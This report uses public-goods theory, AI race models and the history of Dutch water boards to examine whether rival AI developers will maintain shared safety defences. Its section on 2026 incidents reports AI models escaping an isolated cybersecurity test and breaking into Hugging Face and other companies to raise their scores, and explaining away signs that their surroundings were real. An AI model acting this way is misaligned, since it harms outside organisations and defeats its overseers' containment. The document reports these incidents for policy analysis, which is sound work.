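# Shared existential infrastructure as a basis for cooperation among rival AI developers

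## What shared existential infrastructure means

A ring dike is an embankment that surrounds low-lying land and keeps water out. Suppose a dozen farmers own the land inside one, and each maintains the stretch that borders their own fields. They are rivals who sell grain in the same town, so a poor harvest on one farm raises the price the others get. But if one farmer neglects their stretch and water comes through, all twelve farms flood.

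In *Explaining deficiencies of water management in the late medieval Flemish coastal plain*, Soens describes how villages in Holland allotted dike upkeep to individual farms, while regional boards acted as judges and inspectors. Poor maintenance of sea defences was the main cause of the great floods that struck the south-west of the Netherlands between 1400 and 1600, according to *From disaster to sustainability* (2014).

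Shared existential infrastructure is a defence of this sort, one that every party needs in order to survive and that none can maintain alone. The phrase does not appear to be an established term. The closest existing concept is probably Brett Frischmann's definition of infrastructure as "shared means to many ends", which *Transnational Digital Public Infrastructure, Tech Governance, and Industrial Policy* adopts for systems such as web search and browsers. A ring dike is also a shared means, but it serves a single end, and people who lose it cannot make do with a worse service.

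### The basic concepts

A public good is something that benefits everyone in a group whether or not they paid for it. This encourages free riding, which means enjoying the benefit while leaving others to pay for it. If a thousand households are asked to pay into a flood fund, each can reason that its payment will hardly matter, and the fund raises too little money.

It is also hard to exclude people from a common-pool resource, but whatever one user takes leaves less for the others. Canal water is the usual example. If a farmer near the head of the canal keeps the gate open too long, the fields at the far end dry out. A dike's protection is not used up in this way, because keeping one farm dry does not leave the next one less protected.

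With a weakest-link public good, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone. If person i contributes gᵢ, the group gets G = min(g₁, …, gₙ). Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of contributions, G = g₁ + … + gₙ, but Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that this often fails. His example was an island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a piece of the sea dike and the water comes in over the lowest piece.

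Owners on Anarchia have little reason to free ride, because an owner who builds nothing gets flooded along with everyone else. Hirshleifer concluded that groups underprovide weakest-link goods much less than ordinary public goods, and he thought this helped to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters. But the least willing owner decides the height of the dike. If one owner wants two metres and the other is content with one, the first has no reason to build above one metre, since the extra metre would protect nothing.

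Brooks objects to this standard account in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, arguing that the worried owner can build a dike around their own plot. Suppose a square island with sides of length x is split into two equal halves, so that each owner has 2x of seafront. If the worried owner adds x along the inner boundary, the resulting 3x of dike keeps that half dry whatever the neighbour does. The neighbour can use the inner dike and needs only 2x more. Between them they build 5x, whereas a common ring would take 4x. On this island, cooperation saves a worthwhile fifth of the cost, but an owner can survive without it.

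Brooks's objection gives a test for the words "none can keep up alone". A defence counts as shared existential infrastructure only where a private inner ring is impossible or ruinously expensive. Many things rivals might usefully do together will fail that test.

Two more terms concern members who will not do their share. Exit is a member's ability to leave the arrangement and so escape its duties. A company can resign from a voluntary association and go on selling the same product, but when a farmer sells his land, it stays inside the ring and someone still has to maintain its stretch of dike. A backstop authority is an outside power, usually a state, that can step in when members fail to enforce their own rules. Taylor writes in *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation* that the most persuasive justification of the state is that, without one, people would not provide themselves with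 certain public goods.

### The developers and what they could do together

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that builds the most capable AI models. This report most often discusses OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (with its laboratory Google DeepMind) and Meta. A newcomer with enough money and talent can join them, whereas a newcomer can join the landowners inside a ring dike only if one of them sells land.

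The labs compete for customers and researchers, offering the researchers ever larger pay packages, and they compete heavily on speed. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, fears that the incentive to ship products quickly will override investment in safety. He cites Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting models to act as their developers intend) and resigned in May 2024 with the complaint that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Another OpenAI safety researcher, who left a few months later, described the problem more exactly, saying that a lab may want to develop AI responsibly, but others can cut corners to catch up, and this pushes all of them to go faster. The labs have more to gain from skimping than the farmers do, since neglecting safety may win a lab the market, while neglecting the dike only saves a farmer some labour.

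Joint safety work means safety tasks that competing developers do together. Felstead's list of possible collaborations covers most of the ground, and with one addition, the sharing of threat information, it comes to this:

- Labs can warn one another about threats, such as an attempt to steal a model or a new way round its safeguards.
- They can share reports of accidents and near misses, so that the others do not have to repeat the mistake.
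- They can test each other's models, which helps to catch dangerous behaviour that a developer's own tests overlook. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in 2025, on models they had already released.
- They can pool research methods or computing power, so that safety tests do not lose out when computers are scarce.
- They can agree on common standards for testing and managing models.
- They can agree on pacing, for example by pausing development when a model crosses a danger threshold and resuming once safeguards are adequate.

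Some of this already happens through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit founded in 2023 where leading developers share safety and security information. In September 2026, the press reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned a self-regulatory body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

Only part of the list behaves like a dike, where the weakest section limits everyone's protection. Pacing comes closest, since a pause protects nobody for long if one capable lab ignores it. A common standard is also only about as effective as its least careful follower makes it. A threat warning is an ordinary public good. It helps every lab that hears it, including labs that never send one, so some labs may free ride. Research may be closer to what Hirshleifer called a best-shot good, where the largest single contribution sets the level for everyone, because all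 labs can use a safety method that one of them discovers. He found that groups underprovide best-shot goods even more than ordinary ones. An institution that works well for one of these tasks could therefore do badly at another.

### The threats they are said to share

Felstead names three broad dangers. People may misuse models for cyberattacks or to help build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. States or criminals may steal the models. Developers may also lose control of a model, so that it acts against their intentions in ways they fail to notice or cannot stop. A fourth, political danger is that one firm's accident may turn the public and lawmakers against the whole industry.

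Brooks's private ring is a useful check on each danger. It is easiest to imagine for theft, since a lab can guard its own models whatever its rivals do. That protects its trade secrets, but not the lab or anyone else from what a thief does with a model stolen from a less careful competitor. Misuse is similar, because an attacker whom one model refuses can try the next. A lab can build hardly any private ring against loss of control, because good behaviour by its own models is no defence against another lab's. The political danger is somewhere in between, since a lab can try to earn a better reputation than its rivals, but a law passed after a rival's accident will usually bind it too.

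"Existential" also has two meanings here. In the first three cases, the most extreme fear is that humanity won't survive, though how likely that is remains heavily disputed. In the fourth, the fear is that a business won't survive. A company might work hard to protect its business while doing little to protect humanity, so evidence that firms will cooperate to save their industry doesn't necessarily show that they will cooperate to save everyone.

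### The incidents of 2026

These dangers became less hypothetical in July 2026. On July 16 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an unusually automated cyberattack, which it had reported to the police without knowing who was behind it. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. Booth (2026) recounts in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the models were taking a cybersecurity test in what OpenAI had called a "highly isolated environment". They got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, and broke in to improve their scores. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI describes the intrusion as the most severe activity of its kind that it has found, and attributes it mainly to a research model that it uses only internally.

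Other disclosures followed quickly. On July 30 Anthropic reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three cases in which its Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. A week later Meta announced a similar case, which Ortutay (2026) covered in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*. The article also reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had found Anthropic and OpenAI models taking unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during the institute's own tests. Google's case became public in September. Its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Google's Heather Adkins said that the model stopped each time it identified the target as a real company.

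The Anthropic, Meta and Google cases all trace back to one outside testing company, Irregular, and to the same fault, a misconfigured test environment that left the models connected to the internet. The rivals shared a weak point, and apparently none of them knew. Irregular says it notified all the relevant labs in late July, about two months after the Google test. The earliest Claude case dates from January, and Anthropic found it only in August. Faster incident sharing might have led to an earlier fix, but only once someone had noticed the fault.

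Repairing the test environment solved only part of the problem. Anthropic at first regarded its cases as closer to operational failures, but it changed its mind in September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) traced them partly to the models themselves, which had tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In a simulated version of one such test, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic cautions that the simulation may not predict real-world behaviour, and notes that the original tests ran without the cyber safeguards it builds into released models. It also cites the incidents as one reason to support coordinated, verifiable pacing of frontier development.

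The comparison with a dike is imperfect. A farmer who neglects the dike loses the farm, but when OpenAI's containment failed, the intruders ended up in Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI suffered mostly embarrassment. OpenAI also didn't have to tell anyone. Booth reports that the California and New York laws on AI incidents require disclosure only where an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI has since published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of concerning behaviour, but the scheme is voluntary and the company can drop it. If outsiders bear most of the harm and a lab can keep quiet about its failures, the self-interest that Hirshleifer relied on is much weaker.

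The public reaction can restore some of it. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam cited the Hugging Face incident when seeking new language on containment for the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI bill. Such rules would apply well beyond OpenAI. But one lawmaker's proposal is weak evidence of a threat to a whole industry, and the incidents did not stop any of the four companies from doing business.

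The evidence on how rivals behave in such a position is of uneven quality. Theory can show when cooperation would benefit them under certain assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold. Dike boards, irrigation groups and epidemic agreements involved real people with a great deal to lose, though few of them faced a competitor who could win everything by skimping. The groups that lasted also tend to leave the best records. Industry data can link self-policing to accident rates, but usually without a clean comparison group. Laboratory experiments isolate causes better, but they involve small stakes and short time spans. The developers' own record is the most direct evidence, though it covers only a few years and comes largely from the companies themselves. Competition law shows which forms of cooperation are legal, but not whether the developers will cooperate.

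## Theory: when rivals will keep up a common defence

On Hirshleifer's imaginary island of Anarchia, nobody gains by neglecting the dike, but the same islanders might well leave their neighbours to pay for a lighthouse, because contributions to the two combine differently. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian works out who determines the level of protection when it depends on the total effort (sum), the lowest effort (weakest link) or the highest effort (best shot).

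| Rule | Protection everyone gets | Who sets the level | Joint safety tasks that resemble it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | e₁ + … + eₙ | The party with the most to gain relative to its costs | Threat warnings, accident reports, pooled computing power |
| Minimum (weakest link) | min(e₁, …, eₙ) | The party with the least to gain relative to its costs | Common standards, pacing |
| Maximum (best shot) | max(e₁, …, eₙ) | The party with the most to gain relative to its costs | Safety research that every lab can copy |

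Here eᵢ is party i's effort. Under the sum rule, Varian finds that the keenest party does all the work and the others free ride.

Real tasks are often mixtures. When labs test each other's models, for example, their findings about one model add up, but a dangerous model that nobody tested can still harm everyone. In a 1985 correction to his paper, Hirshleifer allowed for such cases by ranking contributions by size and giving the smaller ones more weight.

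### The weakest-link case in numbers

Suppose each unit of protection is worth b to every party, and each unit of effort costs the party that makes it c. Then:

payoff = b × (lowest effort) − c × (own effort)

Let b = 2 and c = 1, and let every owner build three metres of dike. Each gets 2 × 3 − 3 = 3. An owner who stops at two metres saves 1 in costs but loses 2 in protection, and so gets 2 × 2 − 2 = 2. An owner who builds four metres also gets 2, because the extra metre adds no protection. No owner can do better by changing course alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium.

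At every height, dropping a unit costs an owner b − c = 1, and adding one costs c = 1. So nobody gains by free riding, but a group that has built nothing is as stable as one that has settled on one metre or three.

Hirshleifer expected a group to reach the highest level of defence that every member wants. Varian explains why it might. If the members act in turn and can see each other's work, the first to build knows that the rest will match it, up to the level they want themselves. Members who act at the same time have no such assurance. This may be why Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed the theory with players who moved in turn, while *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012) reports that many experiments end at a worse outcome.

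Brooks reproduces a two-party version in which each side either contributes or holds back. Contributing yields 1 if the other side also contributes and −1 if it doesn't, and holding back yields 0, so a party should contribute if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. Larger groups require more assurance, since everyone has to contribute. With five parties, each of the other four must be at least 84% likely to contribute, and with ten parties, each of the other nine must be at least 93% likely.

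A published standard can therefore be useful even if it is weakly enforced, because each party learns from it how much effort to expect from the others. Varian makes this point about the legal standard of due care, which gives people a focal point among many possible levels of effort.

### What happens when skimping wins customers

So far, a party that neglects the dike has gained only the labour it saves. A lab that skimps can also gain a competitive advantage, so let g be that gain for each unit of effort the lab drops below the others. Dropping one unit now changes the lab's payoff by c + g − b, which is g − 1 in the example. Cooperation holds as long as g is below b − c = 1, and breaks down once g exceeds it.

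Suppose four labs each put in three units of effort and g is 1.5. A lab that drops to zero loses its protection but gains 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, which is more than the 3 it had before. The other three now get no protection for their effort, so they drop to zero as well, and the first lab's advantage disappears. All four end up with 0. No lab can repair this alone, since a lab that resumes safety work spends effort and falls behind but still gets no protection.

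The defence in this example is still a pure weakest-link good, so every lab loses all its protection when one lab gives up. But a shared danger isn't enough to keep the labs cooperating if a lab can gain a lot by skimping.

The term b includes only the harm that a party expects to suffer itself, weighted by how likely that party thinks the harm is. If outsiders bear most of the damage, as in the Hugging Face break-in, b might fall to 1.2, and a competitive gain of just over 0.2 would then break cooperation. Raising b, or lowering c or g, makes cooperation easier to sustain. A penalty for each unit dropped has the same effect as lowering g, if someone detects the drop.

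### Larger groups and unequal stakes

Even willing parties make mistakes. If each of five parties has an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Among ten parties it is 40%. The risk that others will fail also weakens each party's motive to contribute. In the all-or-nothing game with b = 2 and c = 1, a party that expects each of the others to fail 5% of the time should still contribute in a group of fourteen but not fifteen.

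The formula assumes that failures are independent, but rivals can share a weak point. Anthropic, Meta and Google, for example, all had trouble in 2026 with test environments from the same outside company. In such cases, the chance that at least one party fails is lower than the formula gives, but several are likely to fail together.

Varian offers a second reason why large groups do worse at weakest-link tasks. A larger group is more likely to include a member with unusually high costs, whose contribution then sets the level for everyone. If all members are identical, he finds that group size makes no difference. Secrecy about costs adds to the difficulty. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg find that when members of a weakest-link group know only their own costs, even the best equilibrium is inefficient.

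The economist Mancur Olson made the classic argument about group size in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that members of large groups contribute too little to goods whose supply is the sum of everyone's contributions, because each member receives only a small part of the benefit. Suppose a threat-warning service costs 10 and would be worth 3 to each of ten labs. Together they would gain 30, but no single lab will pay 10 to get 3. Now suppose one lab is much bigger than the rest and would gain 12. It will pay for the whole service, and the other nine will use it for free. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged".

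That helps with threat sharing, where one or two large labs could cover the cost. It helps little with a common standard or a pause, where the keenest lab may have no better option than to pay for the others' work. A group whose members have similar stakes is better placed to handle weakest-link tasks than a group with one enthusiast.

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international cooperation, extended this kind of analysis to states. Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, distinguishes five types of global public good:

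- Single best efforts need only one capable state, or a few.
- Weakest links depend on the states that contribute least.
- Aggregate efforts depend on what all states do together.
- Mutual restraint means agreeing on what states ought not to do.
- Coordination means agreeing on what they ought to do, as with common standards.

Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate?* (2007), a short notice of Barrett's argument, uses asteroid deflection, polio eradication, climate change and international time as examples. Together they cover every type except mutual restraint. International time is the easiest, because a country that keeps its own time mostly inconveniences itself. A shared format for incident reports would be similar. Pacing belongs under mutual restraint as well as weakest links, because a lab contributes by giving up something profitable. For the same reason, g is likely to be highest for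 pacing.

### Is AI safety a global public good?

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 Oxford report, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues ask whether the concept of a global public good is useful for AI safety. They think it explains why markets may provide too little safety, because a company pays for its own precautions but cannot capture all the benefits. It also gives governments a reason to fund safety and coordinate their efforts. They extend Olson's idea to powerful states, which might benefit everyone else by enforcing safety standards for their own purposes. However, they warn that uncoordinated moves of this kind could also intensify a race.

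The report raises two concerns about calling AI safety a global public good. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that control the most advanced systems may find it easier to avoid theirs. The label also implies that everybody should have access to safety work, but some of this work also advances AI capabilities or requires very capable models, and a lab may have good reasons not to share it with a rival. Safety knowledge of this kind is closer to what economists call a club good, which members share and outsiders cannot use. "AI safety" therefore seems too broad to count as one type of good.

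### Early models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to build advanced AI. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams also have a level of enmity, from 0 (they don't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

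If no team knows its own capability or its rivals', each of the n teams chooses a safety level of s = μ ÷ (enmity × n), up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. With two teams, halving the enmity raises s to 1 and removes the danger.

Surprisingly, the risk is never higher when teams know nothing about capabilities than when they know their own or everyone's. Take two teams with full enmity and μ = 2, so that skill counts for more than it did before. When neither team knows any capabilities, both take full precautions and the risk is zero. When each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak will gamble. When each knows both capabilities, the risk is 42%, because the leader can see how close the other team is and, if the gap is small,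 cuts safety just enough to stay in front. Among fairly friendly teams, knowing both capabilities can be safer than knowing only their own.

The model has a finishing line and gives the teams no chance to respond to one another over time. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, pointed out that AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead. Writing from OpenAI, they listed five factors that make rivals likelier to cooperate on safety:

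- High trust: each expects the other to cooperate.
- Shared upside: both gain a lot if both cooperate.
- Low exposure: a company loses little if it cooperates and its rival doesn't.
- Low advantage: a company gains little by exploiting a rival's cooperation.
- Shared downside: both lose a lot if neither cooperates.

Shared existential infrastructure is an extreme case of shared downside, but shared downside alone may not be enough to make rivals careful. Suppose a lab values mutual care at 3, being the only careful lab at 0, being the only careless lab at 4, and mutual carelessness at 1. If it thinks its rival is 50% likely to be careful, care is worth 1.5 and carelessness 2.5. If mutual carelessness is instead a catastrophe worth −5, the value of carelessness falls to −0.5 and the lab chooses care. But if it is 90% sure that its rival will be careful, care is worth 2.7 and carelessness 3.1,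 so it chooses carelessness. Shared downside is therefore a weaker deterrent when a lab trusts its rival. It works much better if one careless lab is enough to cause the catastrophe, or if the labs deal with each other repeatedly and can retaliate, as Askell and colleagues expect they would.

They also argued that close competition makes cooperation harder, because a small breach may then be enough to take the lead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives this some experimental support. A company may also defect unintentionally, by failing to foresee the consequences of a small safety budget.

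Perceived risk is central to the simulation in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021), in which 100 AI researchers decide whether to follow voluntary ethical norms. The researchers work in groups and tend to copy whoever is doing better. If too few in a group cooperate, everyone in it risks losing part of what they have. Cooperation did best in small groups where it required little sacrifice and members thought failure was a serious risk.

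### Models from 2026

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed v, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Once the leading model gets ahead of safety, a disaster can strike that would end both firms' profits for good. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the disaster rate, λ, which they adjust for the way danger builds up during a race:

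- If λ is below (1 − v)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain joint pacing.
- If λ lies between that value and (1 − v)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
- If λ is above (1 − v)α, pacing is stable and constant racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and v = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In the middle range, both firms prefer pacing to racing, but neither can bring about pacing by slowing down alone. In one example with λ = 0.9, a leader that slows down for a while earns 0.3396 if its rival never slows down, compared with 0.3448 from racing. Pacing can last in this range because each firm knows that a breach would set off a race.

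That threat works only if rivals can see the breach. If new models stay hidden inside a company until release, a firm can build up a lead before its rival reacts, and in the middle range pacing fails once the delay is long enough. Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals can increase the danger, but they modelled a single race to a finishing line, where knowing that a rival is close gives a firm a reason to gamble. In a long contest, the same knowledge lets each firm respond to the other's moves. Labs that release one model after another are closer to the long contest, unless they believe that the next model could decide it.

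Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, comes closest to putting a number on g. His labs pass through a "takeoff", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With N labs, each accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs and Gan's values, the threshold is about 8.3% a month, 7.5 points of which come from the contest for the prize. Under a common rule that binds all three labs, the threshold is 0.25%, because slowing everyone equally leaves the odds of winning unchanged. The racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while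 under the common rule they take 69 months and the chance is 6%.

When one lab slows down alone, the others slow only part of the way. Safety requirements don't solve the problem in this model either. If every lab must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the labs race faster and the risk falls only to about 54%. Gan reaches the same conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

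These figures illustrate a mechanism and do not estimate real risks. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three labs would race at that speed. That choice is the main reason the contest plays a large role in the threshold. The contest's share of the extra risk is less certain because it depends on what he changes first. It is 91% if he first removes the contest, and 39% if he first makes each lab count all the danger its own research creates.

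### The values that the models assume

None of these models contains a measured value of b, c or g for any real lab. Estimating b would require the probability of a disaster and the share of the harm that the lab itself would suffer. Askell and colleagues note that a company may give too little weight to the worst outcomes, because it cannot lose more than it is able to pay. The cost c is uncertain because safety work can also make models more capable, which offsets part of the cost.

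The value of g may be smaller than the race models imply. Companies that enter a market late can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and Askell and colleagues cite work suggesting that this often outweighs the benefits of being first, though they chose to analyse the more pessimistic case. The values probably also differ between labs, whereas *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, assumes two identical players and a given rate at which safety improves. In a weakest-link group, a low average g would be little help if one lab's g were too high. With b = 2 and c = 1, four labs might each have a g of 0.5, but a fifth with a g of 1.1 would be enough to make the defence fail.

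## Historical record: Dutch water boards

A Dutch water board is a public body that maintains the dikes, sluices and drainage of one district, using labour or money from local landholders. For centuries, the boards dealt with members who had more to gain by neglecting the dike than by maintaining it. They penalised neglect and, as a last resort, took the member's land.

### How the boards arose and who ran them

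Dikes and sluices serving large areas existed in Flanders, Zeeland and Holland by the twelfth century, but the first documents showing fully formed boards date from the thirteenth, according to *De teloorgang van het poldermodel* (Soens 2023). In Holland, the boards seem to have formed before the count approved them. One of them was Rijnland, the board for the area around Leiden. The historian William TeBrake summarised its early registers in English, and Leiden's local history society, Oud Leiden, published the summaries as *Hoogheemraadschap Rijnland OAR 11, 12, 13*.

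In a charter of 1255, Count Willem II agreed not to interfere with Rijnland's waterworks without the consent of its *heemraden*, the members of the water board. Under a charter of 1286, the dike reeve, who was the count's bailiff, would inspect a dam in the river Spaarne every year with the heemraden. The heemraden would name their own successors, and the count would swear them in within six weeks.

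The larger boards consisted of a dike reeve and five to seven others, drawn from the big landowners: nobles, monasteries and towns. *Dutch Regional Water Authorities* (Havekes and van Dam 2022) describes how they filled vacancies themselves, without elections. In some places in fifteenth-century Holland, however, landholders voted by name among several candidates, according to Soens. A voting list of 1459 survives from a polder (a diked and drained piece of land) with 42 farms, most of them about ten hectares.

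Historians disagree about who founded the boards. Soens credits the free farmers of the coast, who supplied the labour and the money. Van Tielhof (2023), in *Discussies over zes eeuwen waterbeheer en samenleving*, replies that he overlooks who owned the land in the two best-documented cases. In the Alblasserwaard, in Holland's river country, the nobleman Willem van Brederode, who held nine lordships, set up the board by contract with other nobles. In Groningen, the abbey of Aduard owned scattered plots that only a regional system could drain, and its abbot took the lead in creating one. Van Tielhof accepts that the farmers must have supported these schemes, since no noble or abbot could have made them pay for works they thought useless, but she knows of no document that shows farmers taking the initiative.

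Her examples fit Olson's idea that a group does better when one member has enough at stake to get things started. Each of Brederode's nine districts had to give something up, but he gained overall. A farmer with land in only one of them might well have refused.

### How a board enforced the duty

Enforcement began with assigning each landholder a stretch of dike to maintain, in proportion to the land he held. Soens finds the same rule from Flanders to Friesland, starting in the thirteenth century. It applied to everyone from the smallest cottager to the bishop of Utrecht.

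The duty to maintain a dike passed with the land. In 1417, after hearing many witnesses, Rijnland ruled that a man who had bought a house and farmstead on a dike at Osdorp was responsible for the dike. The allotments of work also had to be kept up to date. In 1422 Rijnland told the village of Leiderdorp to redo the allotment for a local canal because nobody could remember who had to do what.

The board also set standards that anyone with a measuring rod could check. In 1330 it required the high dike along the Old Rhine to be five feet high and five feet wide. By 1425 the dike had to be nine feet wide at the base, six feet wide at the top and seven feet above the water, according to Oud Leiden. The owners had until 15 August to finish, and the inspectors would come two days later.

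Inspections took place on fixed dates. In 1441 Rijnland set its main inspections for the first Tuesdays after St Peter's Day in February, May Day, St John's Day in June and St Bavo's Day in October. The dike reeve and four heemraden were enough to make a binding decision. According to Soens, if inspectors from some boards found a bad stretch, they stayed there until the owner had repaired it, eating and drinking at his expense.

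Fines came next. A local board at Alphen could impose up to three pounds in 1410. In 1422 Rijnland threatened the residents of Tetrode and Albrechtsberg with its highest fine, twice seventy pounds, if they did not build twenty rods of dike on time. In 1424 it threatened landholders with a fine of ten pounds if they did not raise and widen the Rhine dike by Christmas Eve.

If an owner still did nothing, an official could advance the money and charge the owner double. In May 1449 Rijnland banished six men until they repaid twice what the dike reeve had advanced for them, presumably for repairs. Oud Leiden also lists a woman, Geertruyt Geryt Goemen, whom the board threatened with banishment on the same terms. The work could be done without waiting for the owner, and the double charge kept owners from using the board as a source of cheap credit.

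Owners who did not pay could lose their land. Under a Rijnland rule of 1429, officials could also take other property if the seized land was worth less than the debt. Failing to turn out in an emergency could also lead to the loss of land. DBNL's *Van de dorpen de dyke ende dam bewaren sollen weder de vloet* contains a Middle Dutch version of the Saxon Mirror, a medieval German law book, under which anyone who lived behind a dike, owed work on it and ignored the alarm at a breach forfeited his land inside the dike. On 13 April 1423, Rijnland ordered the village of Aalsmeer to send a hundred men with boats and tools to a breach at Spaarnwoude, to arrive before sunrise a week later.

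Whole villages were harder to punish, because a board could not flood one village and keep its neighbours dry behind the same dike. It could, however, block the village's drainage. In 1435 Rijnland threatened to dam one peat district's outlet unless the residents accepted their share of the maintenance. The next year it told the dike reeve to block a canal and sluice that served Hazerswoude and Benthuizen, which had neglected their duties. Hogeveen had also long refused its share. Oud Leiden's *Jan van Hout* records that in 1449 the board agreed to postpone damming Hogeveen's drainage route if the residents paid at the same rate as their neighbours and obeyed the rules on digging peat.

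The peat rules applied to people who profited by damaging the common flood defences. Landholders dug peat to sell or burn, which could eventually turn their land into water. Rijnland banned digging near its boundary embankment in 1394, and from 1417 it made diggers plant alders. It repeated the planting rule in 1421, 1429 and 1435, probably because diggers were not complying, and in 1437 it called the city of Leiden to account over the rule.

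The penalties, from three pounds to banishment, form a system of graduated sanctions, which start small and rise with repeated or serious breaches. But most of the entries record orders and threats, and they rarely show whether people obeyed or how often anyone lost a farm.

### From labour to a common tax

Later, the boards took over the maintenance, hired labourers and contractors to do it, and taxed landholders in proportion to their land. Dutch historians call this *gemeenmaking*, or making common. Davids's *Consensus en conflict in waterbeheer* defines it as the change from supervising the people who owed maintenance to taking responsibility for the works. The money levy reached coastal Flanders around 1270 or 1280, but some regions kept the old system into the nineteenth century. A drawing of 1789 still shows numbered posts along the Waal river dike, marking each person's stretch.

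Soens attributes the Flemish change to a shift in land ownership. Townspeople were buying the land and letting it on short leases, so the owner no longer farmed behind the dike and the tenant might soon leave. Neither was well placed to do the dike work in person.

Van Tielhof puts more weight on the landscape. The soft ground behind the dikes sank, so a dike that had once protected a small farming community on the coast came to protect a much larger region. The coastal farmers still had to do all the work, while people further inland benefited without contributing. A common tax could make the inland owners contribute. Many farmers probably welcomed it because they wanted to specialise and had no time for dike work. Townspeople did force the tax on reluctant farmers in some places, apparently including the IJssel near Doesburg in the late seventeenth century, but van Tielhof did not find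 this to be the general pattern.

Before the tax, each owner maintained his own stretch, so the dike was a weakest-link good, only as strong as its worst-kept stretch. With a common fund, one unpaid bill made the budget slightly smaller, and the board could spend what it had on the weakest spot. But an owner who didn't pay no longer left a gap in front of his own fields, so free riding became more attractive. Van Tielhof regards free riding as the dominant problem in the history of Dutch water management.

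The inland owners seldom volunteered. In van Tielhof's *Forced Solidarity* (2015) and her later book, as Soens summarises them, four conditions made it possible to spread the costs more widely:

- The rural economy had to be sufficiently developed.
- A higher authority had to promote the change.
- The hinterland had to be large enough to provide real help.
- A flood often had to frighten people into agreeing.

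At Bunschoten, on the Zuiderzee, the group that paid grew substantially only after outside arbitration. An abbot arbitrated in 1301, the area's ruling bishop in 1409, the bishopric's highest official in 1467 and a committee of the States of Utrecht in 1603.

These outsiders acted as a fairly weak backstop authority, and Van Tielhof thinks their weakness helped. In the German principalities, rulers often imposed common maintenance, and quite a few of these schemes collapsed. Dutch authorities lacked the power to do this, so they supplied ideas, structured the negotiations and offered subsidies. This was slow, but landholders who had agreed to a reform seldom reversed it. Still, some attempts at reform failed, including those in 1405 and 1436 to create a single board for the whole West Frisian ring dike.

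### How the boards failed

Coastal Flanders adopted the tax early but still lost a great deal of land. Soens reports that 45 parishes disappeared in Zeeland Flanders alone between the end of the thirteenth century and the end of the sixteenth. At least sixteen severe storm surges hit the southern Low Countries between 1280 and 1570, or about one every eighteen years.

Bad weather only partly explains why flood disasters became more frequent. Soens (2013), in *Flood Security in the Medieval and Early Modern North Sea Area*, argues that an increasingly distorted allocation of flood protection also helped to cause the increase. His earlier book, *De spade in de dijk* (Soens 2009), had connected absentee landlords with lower investment and a higher risk of flooding, and Soens (2011) followed the funding of Flemish flood control over the long term. A landlord in Bruges had less reason to invest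 in protection than the farmers on a polder, because he lost only some rent in a flood, while they lost their homes and livelihoods.

Everyone still relied on the same flood defences, but the danger was no longer shared equally, and the people with less to lose also gained more control. The Blankenberge board, the largest in Flanders, had long held its general meetings at the drainage sluice or in a country church, but around 1400 it began holding more of them in the centre of Bruges.

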